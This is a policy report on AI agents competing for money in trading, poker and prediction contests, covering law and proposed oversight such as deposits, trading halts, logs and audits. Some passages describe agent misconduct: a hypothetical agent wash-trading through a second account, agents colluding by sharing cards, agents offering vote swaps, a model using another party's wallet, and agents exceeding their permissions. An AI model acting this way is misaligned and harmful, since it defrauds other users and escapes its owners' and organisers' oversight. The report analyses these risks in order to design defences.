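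The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, such as firms' duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 it also began the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which covers agents acting for consumers. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed that financial firms follow risk-management guidelines that cover agents by name. In Hong Kong, the head of the securities regulator said human review of every step is unrealistic and promised guidance that keeps people accountable (The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026)). All three regulators deal mainly with licensed firms, which leaves out most contest platforms.

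### Why an agent can't be the customer

US brokers must collect a customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for an individual. An agent has none of these. Its owner could set up a company to hold the account, but then the company would be the customer, and the broker would check the people behind it. ERC-8004's identity tokens don't help, because they identify a piece of software without showing who can be sued over it.

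*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent's authority as derived from the account holder's. The account holder lends the agent permissions and can take them back, and the agent can't have more than the account holder has. A 15-year-old barred from betting therefore can't get around the age limit by using an agent. Partly for this reason, some brokers keep a human step. Futu, based in Hong Kong, lets an AI assistant carry out a strategy but requires customers to confirm with their account password, according to VietTimes.

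An agent can make a binding contract without being a party to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in unexpected ways.

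If an owner tells an agent to spend at most $500 and it agrees to spend $5,000, the owner is probably bound by the deal unless the seller had reason to know about the limit. The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, such as typing 100 instead of 10 when the machine gives them no chance to correct it. It isn't clear that this helps an owner whose agent makes the mistake.

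Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led a customer's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that doing so broke its contract with the customer. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program always did the same thing with the same input. This test is hard to apply to an agent that may respond differently to the same input, and whose model comes from one company, its harness from another and its instructions from the owner.

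An organiser also needs to know which person receives the winnings. A US organiser that pays someone $2,000 or more in prizes in a year generally has to report it to the tax authority, with the winner's name and taxpayer number, and it must avoid paying people under sanctions. Software can send USDC to any wallet, but the organiser doesn't know who received it. This gives dev.fun and Colosseum a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to withhold prizes from agents that no human has claimed.

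### Skill, chance and the entry fee

In most of the United States, an unlicensed contest is illegal gambling if entrants pay to take part, the result depends on chance, and there is a prize. A contest that lacks any one of these elements is usually not illegal gambling. Metaculus and Colosseum charged no entry fee, so their prizes raised little gambling risk even if luck decided who won.

Once there is a fee, the organiser usually has to argue that skill decides the result. In many states the test is whether skill or chance predominates, but New York's statute covers games that depend on chance "in a material degree", even if skill matters too. In *United States v. DiCristina*, a trial judge concluded from statistical evidence that skill predominates in poker, but in 2013 an appeals court restored the defendant's conviction because federal law relied on New York's stricter definition.

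How much skill matters also depends on how long a contest lasts. Suppose a good poker agent wins 5 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands on average, with a standard deviation of 90. Its chance of being ahead is only 57 percent after 1,000 hands, but 96 percent after 100,000. A seven-day trading contest is more like the shorter run, so its organiser would struggle to show that the winner was the best trader.

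The source of the prize also affects whether an entry fee counts as a bet. Suppose ten entrants each pay $100 and the winner gets $950. If the prize comes from their fees, each entrant has in effect staked $100 against the other nine. If the organiser has guaranteed the prize, it would still owe $950 if only three people entered, and would lose $650. In *Humphrey v. Viacom* (2007), a federal court in New Jersey held that entry fees for fantasy sports weren't bets, partly because the organiser had fixed the prizes in advance and couldn't win them itself. Courts in other states may decide differently.

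Senpi's trading contest is hard to classify under these tests. Its users pay trading fees rather than an entry fee, and they get trades in return. But part of those fees funds the prizes, and an owner who trades more than planned just to reach the weekly minimum has arguably paid to enter.

Credits that can't be exchanged for cash can still fall under gambling law. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court held that virtual casino chips were a "thing of value" under Washington state law because players needed them to keep playing. dev.fun's card-game credits, which buy more cards, could face the same argument in Washington.

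British law is stricter about games that mix skill and chance. The Gambling Act 2005 counts them as games of chance even if great skill can eliminate the luck, so a poker site needs a licence whether people or agents play. Section 11 also treats a contest as betting if people pay to guess the result of an event and the best guess wins a prize. A forecasting tournament like Metaculus's might fall under that section if it charged British entrants a fee.

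In the CFTC's view, US prediction markets are exempt from ordinary gambling law because federal law treats their contracts as financial products. Cohen (2026), in *Trump administration proposes new rules on prediction markets*, compares trading these contracts to trading soybean futures. Most states disagree about sports bets, and The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. Until the courts settle it, an agent on a federally approved exchange could place a bet that its owner's home state considers illegal.

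### One agent, two accounts and a volume prize

Suppose a platform pays $20,000 each week to the agent that trades the most. An owner deposits $50,000 and tells an agent to win the prize. The agent opens a second account and trades $10,000 worth of a little-known token between the two accounts 1,000 times, for a total volume of $10 million. The platform charges each side 0.05 percent, so the fees come to $10,000 and the owner keeps the other $10,000 of the prize.

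Other users' agents detect the volume, as DX Terminal Pro's agents detected buying, and buy a million tokens in total, at an average of 12 cents each. When the contest ends, the price drops back to 8 cents and those users have lost $40,000. The honest runner-up has also lost the $20,000 prize.

The platform has the simplest claim against the agent's owner. If its terms ban trading with oneself, the owner has broken a contract, even if the owner didn't know what the agent was doing. The platform can refuse to pay the prize or sue to get it back.

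A US regulator would usually have to prove more than an EU one. For shares, the purpose of the trades matters, and in law an agent can't have a purpose of its own. For cryptocurrencies, the CFTC could rely on recklessness, which is easier to prove than the intent to deceive that criminal fraud requires. An owner who saw the agent open a second account and let it continue might be reckless, but one who gave a vague instruction and never looked might only be careless. MiCA's definition of manipulation includes trades likely to give misleading signals about demand, unless there is a legitimate reason for them. The regulator of an EU platform could therefore concentrate on what the trades did to the market.

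The users who lost $40,000 are in a weaker position than the platform. They had no contract with the owner, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The users would probably need to prove fraud or sue under a manipulation law that allows private lawsuits. They would also have to show that the fake volume caused their purchases, which may require logs that only their own agents' operators hold.

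The runner-up can demand the $20,000 from the platform because the platform promised a prize to the agent with the most volume under its rules. Users who lost money trading would find it harder to recover their losses, although the platform created the incentive for the fake trades and collected $10,000 in fees on them. A registered US exchange or an authorised EU platform must monitor for manipulation. An unregistered platform may have only the duties in its own terms, which often disclaim responsibility for what agents do. EU and UK consumer law can invalidate such terms if they are unfair.

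The platform is in a worse position if it knew that the same person owned both accounts. Software can easily block trades between accounts with the same verified owner, so a platform that had verified its users and still counted the volume would have little excuse. A platform that accepted anonymous wallets might not have known, which arguably rewards platforms for checking less. The CFTC has recently named rewards for aggressive volume targets as a possible source of manipulative trading (Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes New Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules*), so US platforms will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such trading.

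A platform that also writes the prompt and runs the harness is much closer to being the trader. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims decision over a few hundred dollars has little weight elsewhere, but a court would probably also reject a platform's attempt to blame its own agent.

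**The model developer** is the hardest party to hold liable. It didn't choose the trades, usually has no contract with the other users, and can point to terms that forbid illegal use. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not pure trading losses. A claim would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model as a safe trader, or knew that the model tended to trade with itself and didn't disclose it. Nof1 plans to offer its own trading models on its own consumer platform, so it could be developer, harness maker and platform at once, and its customers wouldn't have to work out which of three companies was at fault.

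**No operator.** All these claims depend on somebody running the market. Some blockchain exchanges are programs that nobody can change or switch off, and under its preamble, MiCA doesn't cover fully decentralised services with no intermediary. In *Risley v. Uniswap Labs* (2023), a New York federal judge dismissed claims by buyers of scam tokens on the Uniswap exchange. She held that its developers weren't liable for what unknown token issuers had done with the software, and an appeals court upheld the core of that ruling in 2025.

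However, calling a market decentralised doesn't always protect the people behind it from liability. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO, a group whose members governed a trading program by voting with tokens. In 2023 a court treated the group as an association that could be liable and ordered it to pay about $643,000. The judgment is a weak precedent because nobody appeared to defend the case. A court order also doesn't reveal who owns the wallets, so if the agent's owner is anonymous too, the users who lost $40,000 may have nobody to sue.

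## Proposals for overseeing platforms where agents compete for money

Existing law can leave users with nobody to sue when an agent costs them money, so researchers and governments have proposed ways to prevent such losses or to make somebody pay for them in advance. Most proposals are theory or voluntary guidance, and nobody appears to have fully tested any of them on a contest platform. Platforms and stock exchanges already use simpler controls, which an organiser could combine with a deposit from each agent's owner.

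### Separating agent markets from the human economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to end up trading in the same markets as people unless somebody plans otherwise. They worry that a sudden crash among agents could then spread to the rest of the economy. All seven work at Google DeepMind, which builds agents and would benefit if the public trusted an agent economy.

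One proposal centers on permeability, which is how far events inside an agent market can affect the economy outside it, and vice versa. Designers could make a market less permeable by giving agents a separate currency and restricting its exchange for dollars.

Suppose 40 agents each start a contest with 1,000 credits, which can only be exchanged at the end for a share of a $50,000 pool. Each credit is worth $1.25. If one agent exploits a fault to create 360,000 extra credits, the value of each credit falls to 12.5 cents. The organiser still pays out $50,000 and outsiders lose nothing, but the cheating agent's owner collects $45,125 and the other 39 owners get $125 each instead of $1,250. Separation therefore protects outsiders much better than it protects the other entrants.

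DX Terminal Pro tried a partial version of this by keeping human traders out of its market until the end, but the agents traded their users' ether, so users lost real money.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose oversight in layers. Software would watch trades as they happen and freeze suspicious accounts, and people would review only the hardest cases. This makes sense when agents trade faster than people can review the trades, but an agent whose account is wrongly frozen can't sell an asset as its price falls. Planted text could also manipulate an overseer built on a language model.

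The researchers accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and that no single company or government can decide how sealed off agent markets are. They recommend pilots, supervised by regulators, in which agents do tasks such as managing a university campus's energy grid. No regulator appears to have run one yet.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published a framework for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The current text is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance is voluntary but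 organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA prefers limits in software to limits in prompts, and wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. Onchain trades are normally irreversible, so under a strict reading a person would have to approve every trade, which would end most of the contests in this report. IMDA also describes a looser arrangement that would suit these contests better, in which only payments above a set amount need approval.

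Companies have tried parts of the framework. Dayos, a Singapore software firm, told IMDA that an agent handles 60 percent of its internal IT requests without an engineer, because those actions are minor and reversible. An engineer must approve the agent's fix for another 30 percent, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10 percent. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't involve agents that compete.

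Contest organisers have a harder job than Dayos because they admit strangers' agents and may never see the agents' prompts. IMDA acknowledges that testing gets harder when agents cross organisational boundaries. Many entrants in the Moltbook hackathon ran OpenClaw, which IMDA advises against using unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions.

The US work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards, launched an initiative on agents that covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST also planned listening sessions on what hinders the use of AI in finance and other sectors.

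Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST's paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses. In November NIST (2026) published a draft list of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that NIST will coordinate industry rather than issue mandates, but that its guidance will become standard practice. The guidance would help a platform decide how to identify an agent, but wouldn't cover how large a deposit to demand or when to stop a contest.

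### Certification in return for access

Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should have to admit any agent that meets a verifiable standard, but could refuse agents that fail it. Among other things, the account holder must have authorised the agent and be able to revoke that permission, and the agent must leave records that others can audit and respect limits on how often it contacts the platform.

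One argument against giving platforms complete control is that it would discourage useful investment. Suppose an owner spends $20,000 adapting an agent to one exchange and expects to earn $30,000. Once the owner has spent this, the exchange can demand $25,000 for access. The owner does better by paying than by walking away, but loses $15,000 on the whole project. An owner who foresees this won't build the agent. Giving owners complete control would instead encourage too much risk-taking, because they keep the profit while other people bear some of the risk.

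Certification is a reasonable compromise for brokers and exchanges, which have both good and bad reasons to exclude rivals' software. It matters less for contests, whose organisers want agents to enter.

Agents are also hard to certify because they change so easily. DXRG changed how often its agents traded by moving one sentence about fees in their prompt, so a certificate for last week's prompt may be poor evidence of how this week's agent will behave. Recertifying an agent after every edit would be safer but slow and expensive. Zhang and Xu support their proposal with a mathematical model and simulations that they call illustrative, not with a trial. The closest existing system may be ERC-8004's validation registry, which showed no sign of use by mid-May 2026.

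### Letting affected people fund or stop an agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose letting the people an agent affects decide whether it gets computing power. Supporters would pay into one fund and opponents into another. If the supporters' fund exceeded the opponents' by enough, the agent would receive a limited computing budget for the next period, enforced by the chips it runs on. The company deploying the agent would also post a bond against harm.

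The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so many small contributions count for more than one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters pay 4 units each, which gives (5 × 2)² = 100, and one opponent pays 36, which gives 36. The supporters win even though they paid only 20 units in total.

The result depends on knowing which identities belong to separate people. If the opponent split the 36 units among three fake identities, each would contribute 12 and the total would be 108, enough to beat the supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies identities.

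The proposal covers only agents whose effects are reversible and fall on a definable group of people. It leaves open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it. This is a serious gap, because an agent that can persuade customers can probably persuade voters too.

In a competition, owners of losing agents could also pay to stop the leader, and the votes are too slow to halt a crash. They might work better for deciding whether a platform should run another season, with each owner voting on the season rather than on a particular rival. So far the proposal exists only as a formal model.

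### What dev.fun already does

dev.fun shows its poker games to the public one hand late so that agents can't read live tables. If the display includes players' hidden cards, an agent watching live could see what its opponents held before deciding whether to bet. The delay removes that advantage, although the agent can still study how opponents played earlier hands.

The delay can't stop two agents at the same table from privately telling each other their cards. dev.fun refuses to pay agents it catches coordinating, but it doesn't state in its rules how many it has caught, so outsiders can't judge how well its checks work.

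In its prediction games, by contrast, submissions appear in a public feed almost immediately, so an agent that waits could copy a successful rival. Publishing the predictions only after entries close would prevent this with little downside, though spectators might find the contest duller.

Keeping winnings separate from playing funds protects a prize even if the agent leaks its key. This protection depends on dev.fun, which decides who gets paid and holds each prize until the winner has named a separate wallet.

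### Trading halts

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too far. In the United States, trading normally halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

A five-second trading halt appears to have helped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated selling contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in S&P 500 futures, and CFTC and SEC staff later reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and prices soon began to recover.

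China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market's fall reached 7 percent within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, and trading ended less than half an hour after the day began. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. Traders who expect a halt have reason to sell while they still can, and the small gap between the two limits probably made the selling worse.

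Other evidence on trading halts is mixed. In March 2020, US trading halted four times when the index fell 7 percent. The index never fell as far as the 13 percent limit, but on three of those days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts in single shares with similar periods without a halt, and found that volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher on the first full day after a halt. Halts often coincide with important news, which may explain some of the difference.

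A trading halt gives human traders time to think and find buyers. It may do less for agents that share a model, because they may all make the same decision again 15 minutes later. Exchanges usually reopen with an auction, which collects orders and fills them at one price. The auction could help agents more than the pause does.

Suppose a simple trading pool holds 100 ether and 1,000 coins, and ten agents want to sell 100 coins each. If they sell one after another, the first gets 9.1 ether before fees and the last gets 2.6. If the platform combines the sales and divides the proceeds equally, each gets 5 ether. In DX Terminal Pro, where agents made 438 sales of one memecoin a few seconds apart, combining the orders would have removed the advantage of selling early but wouldn't have prevented the fall in price.

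No one can stop trading on a blockchain exchange that has no operator. A contest organiser can still stop its own agents, but prices in the outside market keep changing while the agents are stopped.

### How large a deposit deters cheating

An owner who cheats keeps the gain, *G*, if nobody notices. If the organiser detects the cheating, the owner gets nothing and forfeits a deposit, *F*. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating pays on average if

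(1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*.

If cheating gains $10,000 and has a 30 percent chance of being detected, the expected gain is $7,000 and the expected loss is 0.3*F*, where *F* is the deposit. The deposit must therefore exceed about $23,300, more than twice the prize, to make cheating unprofitable on average.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed for a $10,000 gain | Deposit needed for a $2,500 gain |
|---|---|---|
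| 30% | $23,333 | $5,833 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| 80% | $2,500 | $625 |
| 95% | $526 | $132 |

Better detection and smaller prizes both reduce the deposit, and they are usually kinder to honest entrants than asking for $23,300.

False accusations make the deposit less effective because honest owners risk losing it too. If the organiser wrongly punishes an honest owner with probability *q*, the deposit must exceed (1 − *p*)*G*/(*p* − *q*). With *q* at 5 percent, the required deposit rises from $23,300 to $28,000.

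The owner must post the deposit because an agent can lose only what its wallet holds. If the wallet holds $500, a $23,300 fine takes at most $500, and cheating still yields an average profit of $6,850. The owner can then abandon the wallet and start a new agent. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell described the general problem that people who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to avoid it.

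A deposit gives an agent's owner a reason to choose a model, instructions and a harness that make cheating less likely, though the risk of losing the money may not affect the agent's own behaviour. The organiser should collect the deposit before the contest because an anonymous owner who only promises to pay can disappear.

### A $50,000 contest, step by step

Suppose a sponsor has $50,000 for a four-week contest in which 40 agents trade cryptocurrencies. It could give each agent $500 to trade with, offer eight prizes of $2,500, and spend the remaining $10,000 on checks and appeals. Because the sponsor supplies the trading money and gets back whatever is left, users don't risk their savings. These sums are illustrative, and a different kind of contest would need different ones.

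Each owner passes an identity check and enters one agent. Owners agree in writing not to manipulate prices, trade with themselves, coordinate with rivals or make false statements to get money. They submit the agent's prompt and model version, which they may change once a week if they record the change. During a practice week with pretend money, the organiser plants a prompt injection and tries forbidden trades to confirm that the limits work.

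Each owner deposits $500 at entry. The eight provisional winners add $1,500 before the organiser audits them, so most honest entrants never have to put up more than $500. With $2,000 at stake and a $2,500 prize, cheating loses money on average if the audit catches more than 56 percent of cheaters.

The organiser can test how often the auditors catch cheating by hiding 20 staged cases among the records. If the auditors find 16, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. The auditors may also do worse against tricks that the organiser didn't think to stage. A winner who can't afford $1,500 could agree to a more thorough audit instead. If that audit caught 95 percent of cheats, the original $500 would be enough.

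Each agent has a separate account that can swap five widely traded tokens but can't borrow or send money elsewhere. The agent's only other tools are web search and a notebook. The sponsor can lose at most its $20,000.

Agents still have the usual reason to gamble with a sponsor's money when the top eight win equal prizes. If 39 agents are equally cautious and one takes four times as much risk, with no better judgement, that agent finishes in the top eight about 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if it took the same risk as the others. The organiser should therefore rank agents by risk-adjusted return.

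The harness records everything the model reads and writes, every order, and each time the owner opens the records. The agent can't edit these logs, and the organiser keeps them for at least a year. At one call every 15 minutes, the contest produces about 107,500 calls. People can read only a sample, so software has to check most of them.

Not every platform could supply full logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports an audit of Agentverse, a service for hosting agents, which found that it kept logs for only a limited recent period and offered no way to search them. Full logs also reveal the strategy of an agent's owner, so the organiser should keep them sealed during the contest.

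**Halts.** If an account loses 20 percent in a day, the harness blocks new purchases until the owner responds, but still lets the agent sell. If an agent tries to use a forbidden tool, the harness stops the agent completely. The organiser pauses the whole contest only for a fault that affects many agents, and adds the lost time at the end so the leader can't win by causing a pause. Two people must agree that the problem is fixed before trading restarts.

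**Delayed payout.** The organiser leaves the prizes with an independent company for 30 days while auditing the winners, then pays the prizes into wallets that the agents can't use. With a longer delay, the organiser would find more misconduct, since OpenAI took 91 days to find the case in which its model used another party's test wallet. But honest winners would also have to wait longer, and small developers might need the money sooner.

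**Appeals.** Suppose two of the 40 entrants cheat, and the software flags 80 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest entrants. It will flag 1.6 cheats and 1.9 honest entrants on average, so more than half of those flagged will be innocent. Before losing a deposit, an owner should therefore see the evidence and have 14 days to appeal to three people who don't work for the organiser. Forfeited deposits should go to the entrants the cheating harmed, because an organiser that keeps the money gains from finding people guilty.

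**Incident reports.** The organiser can borrow much of its procedure from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. "Super intelligence" here means highly capable AI. The agencies set out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They wrote the document after several incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions.

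Their definition of an incident is too narrow for a contest because it leaves out actions that an operator or an attacker told the agent to take, such as trading with itself on its owner's orders or making a payment after an outsider tricked it. A contest report should cover both kinds of action, along with failed attempts, and state what happened, who lost money and which limit failed.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has some merit, since only one of the guidance's ten practices is specifically about coordinating with affected parties. The contest organiser should take no more than a day to tell anyone who may have lost money, even if it doesn't yet know the cause, and should publish a full report once the appeals are over.

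### The case for lighter rules

These precautions would be excessive for many contests. LI.FI gave its five agents $5,000 in total, so $10,000 of oversight would have cost twice what the agents could lose. A spending cap without an appeals panel would have been enough for the developer who gave an Arena42 agent 200 credits.

There is a good argument for letting adults risk their own money on an experiment if the platform honestly explains the fees and likely losses. But their consent doesn't cover other people, such as a supplier who receives a false price quote or a trader who buys a manipulated token. The case for light rules is therefore strongest when agents can affect only people who agreed to take part.

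Strict rules can also limit what researchers learn. Circle's contest left agents free to offer vote swaps, which is partly why Circle discovered that they would. A researcher who blocks every kind of misconduct learns whether the block works, but not how often agents would misbehave without it. Where possible, researchers can allow misconduct in a closed contest with sponsored funds.

The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules may drive owners to platforms without rules. Suppose 100 owners lose an average of $100 each on a lightly regulated platform. Strict rules cut the average loss to $20 for owners who stay, but those who leave for an anonymous platform lose $400 each. If 30 leave, total losses rise from $10,000 to $13,400. In this example, the rules reduce total losses only if fewer than about 21 percent of owners leave.

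Nobody appears to have measured how many owners these requirements would drive away. Identity checks and large deposits seem most likely to do so, whereas a spending cap or a stop button burdens an honest owner very little. An organiser could therefore require caps, logs and a way to stop every agent in even the smallest contest, and add deposits and audits only when prizes are large or agents can reach outsiders' money.
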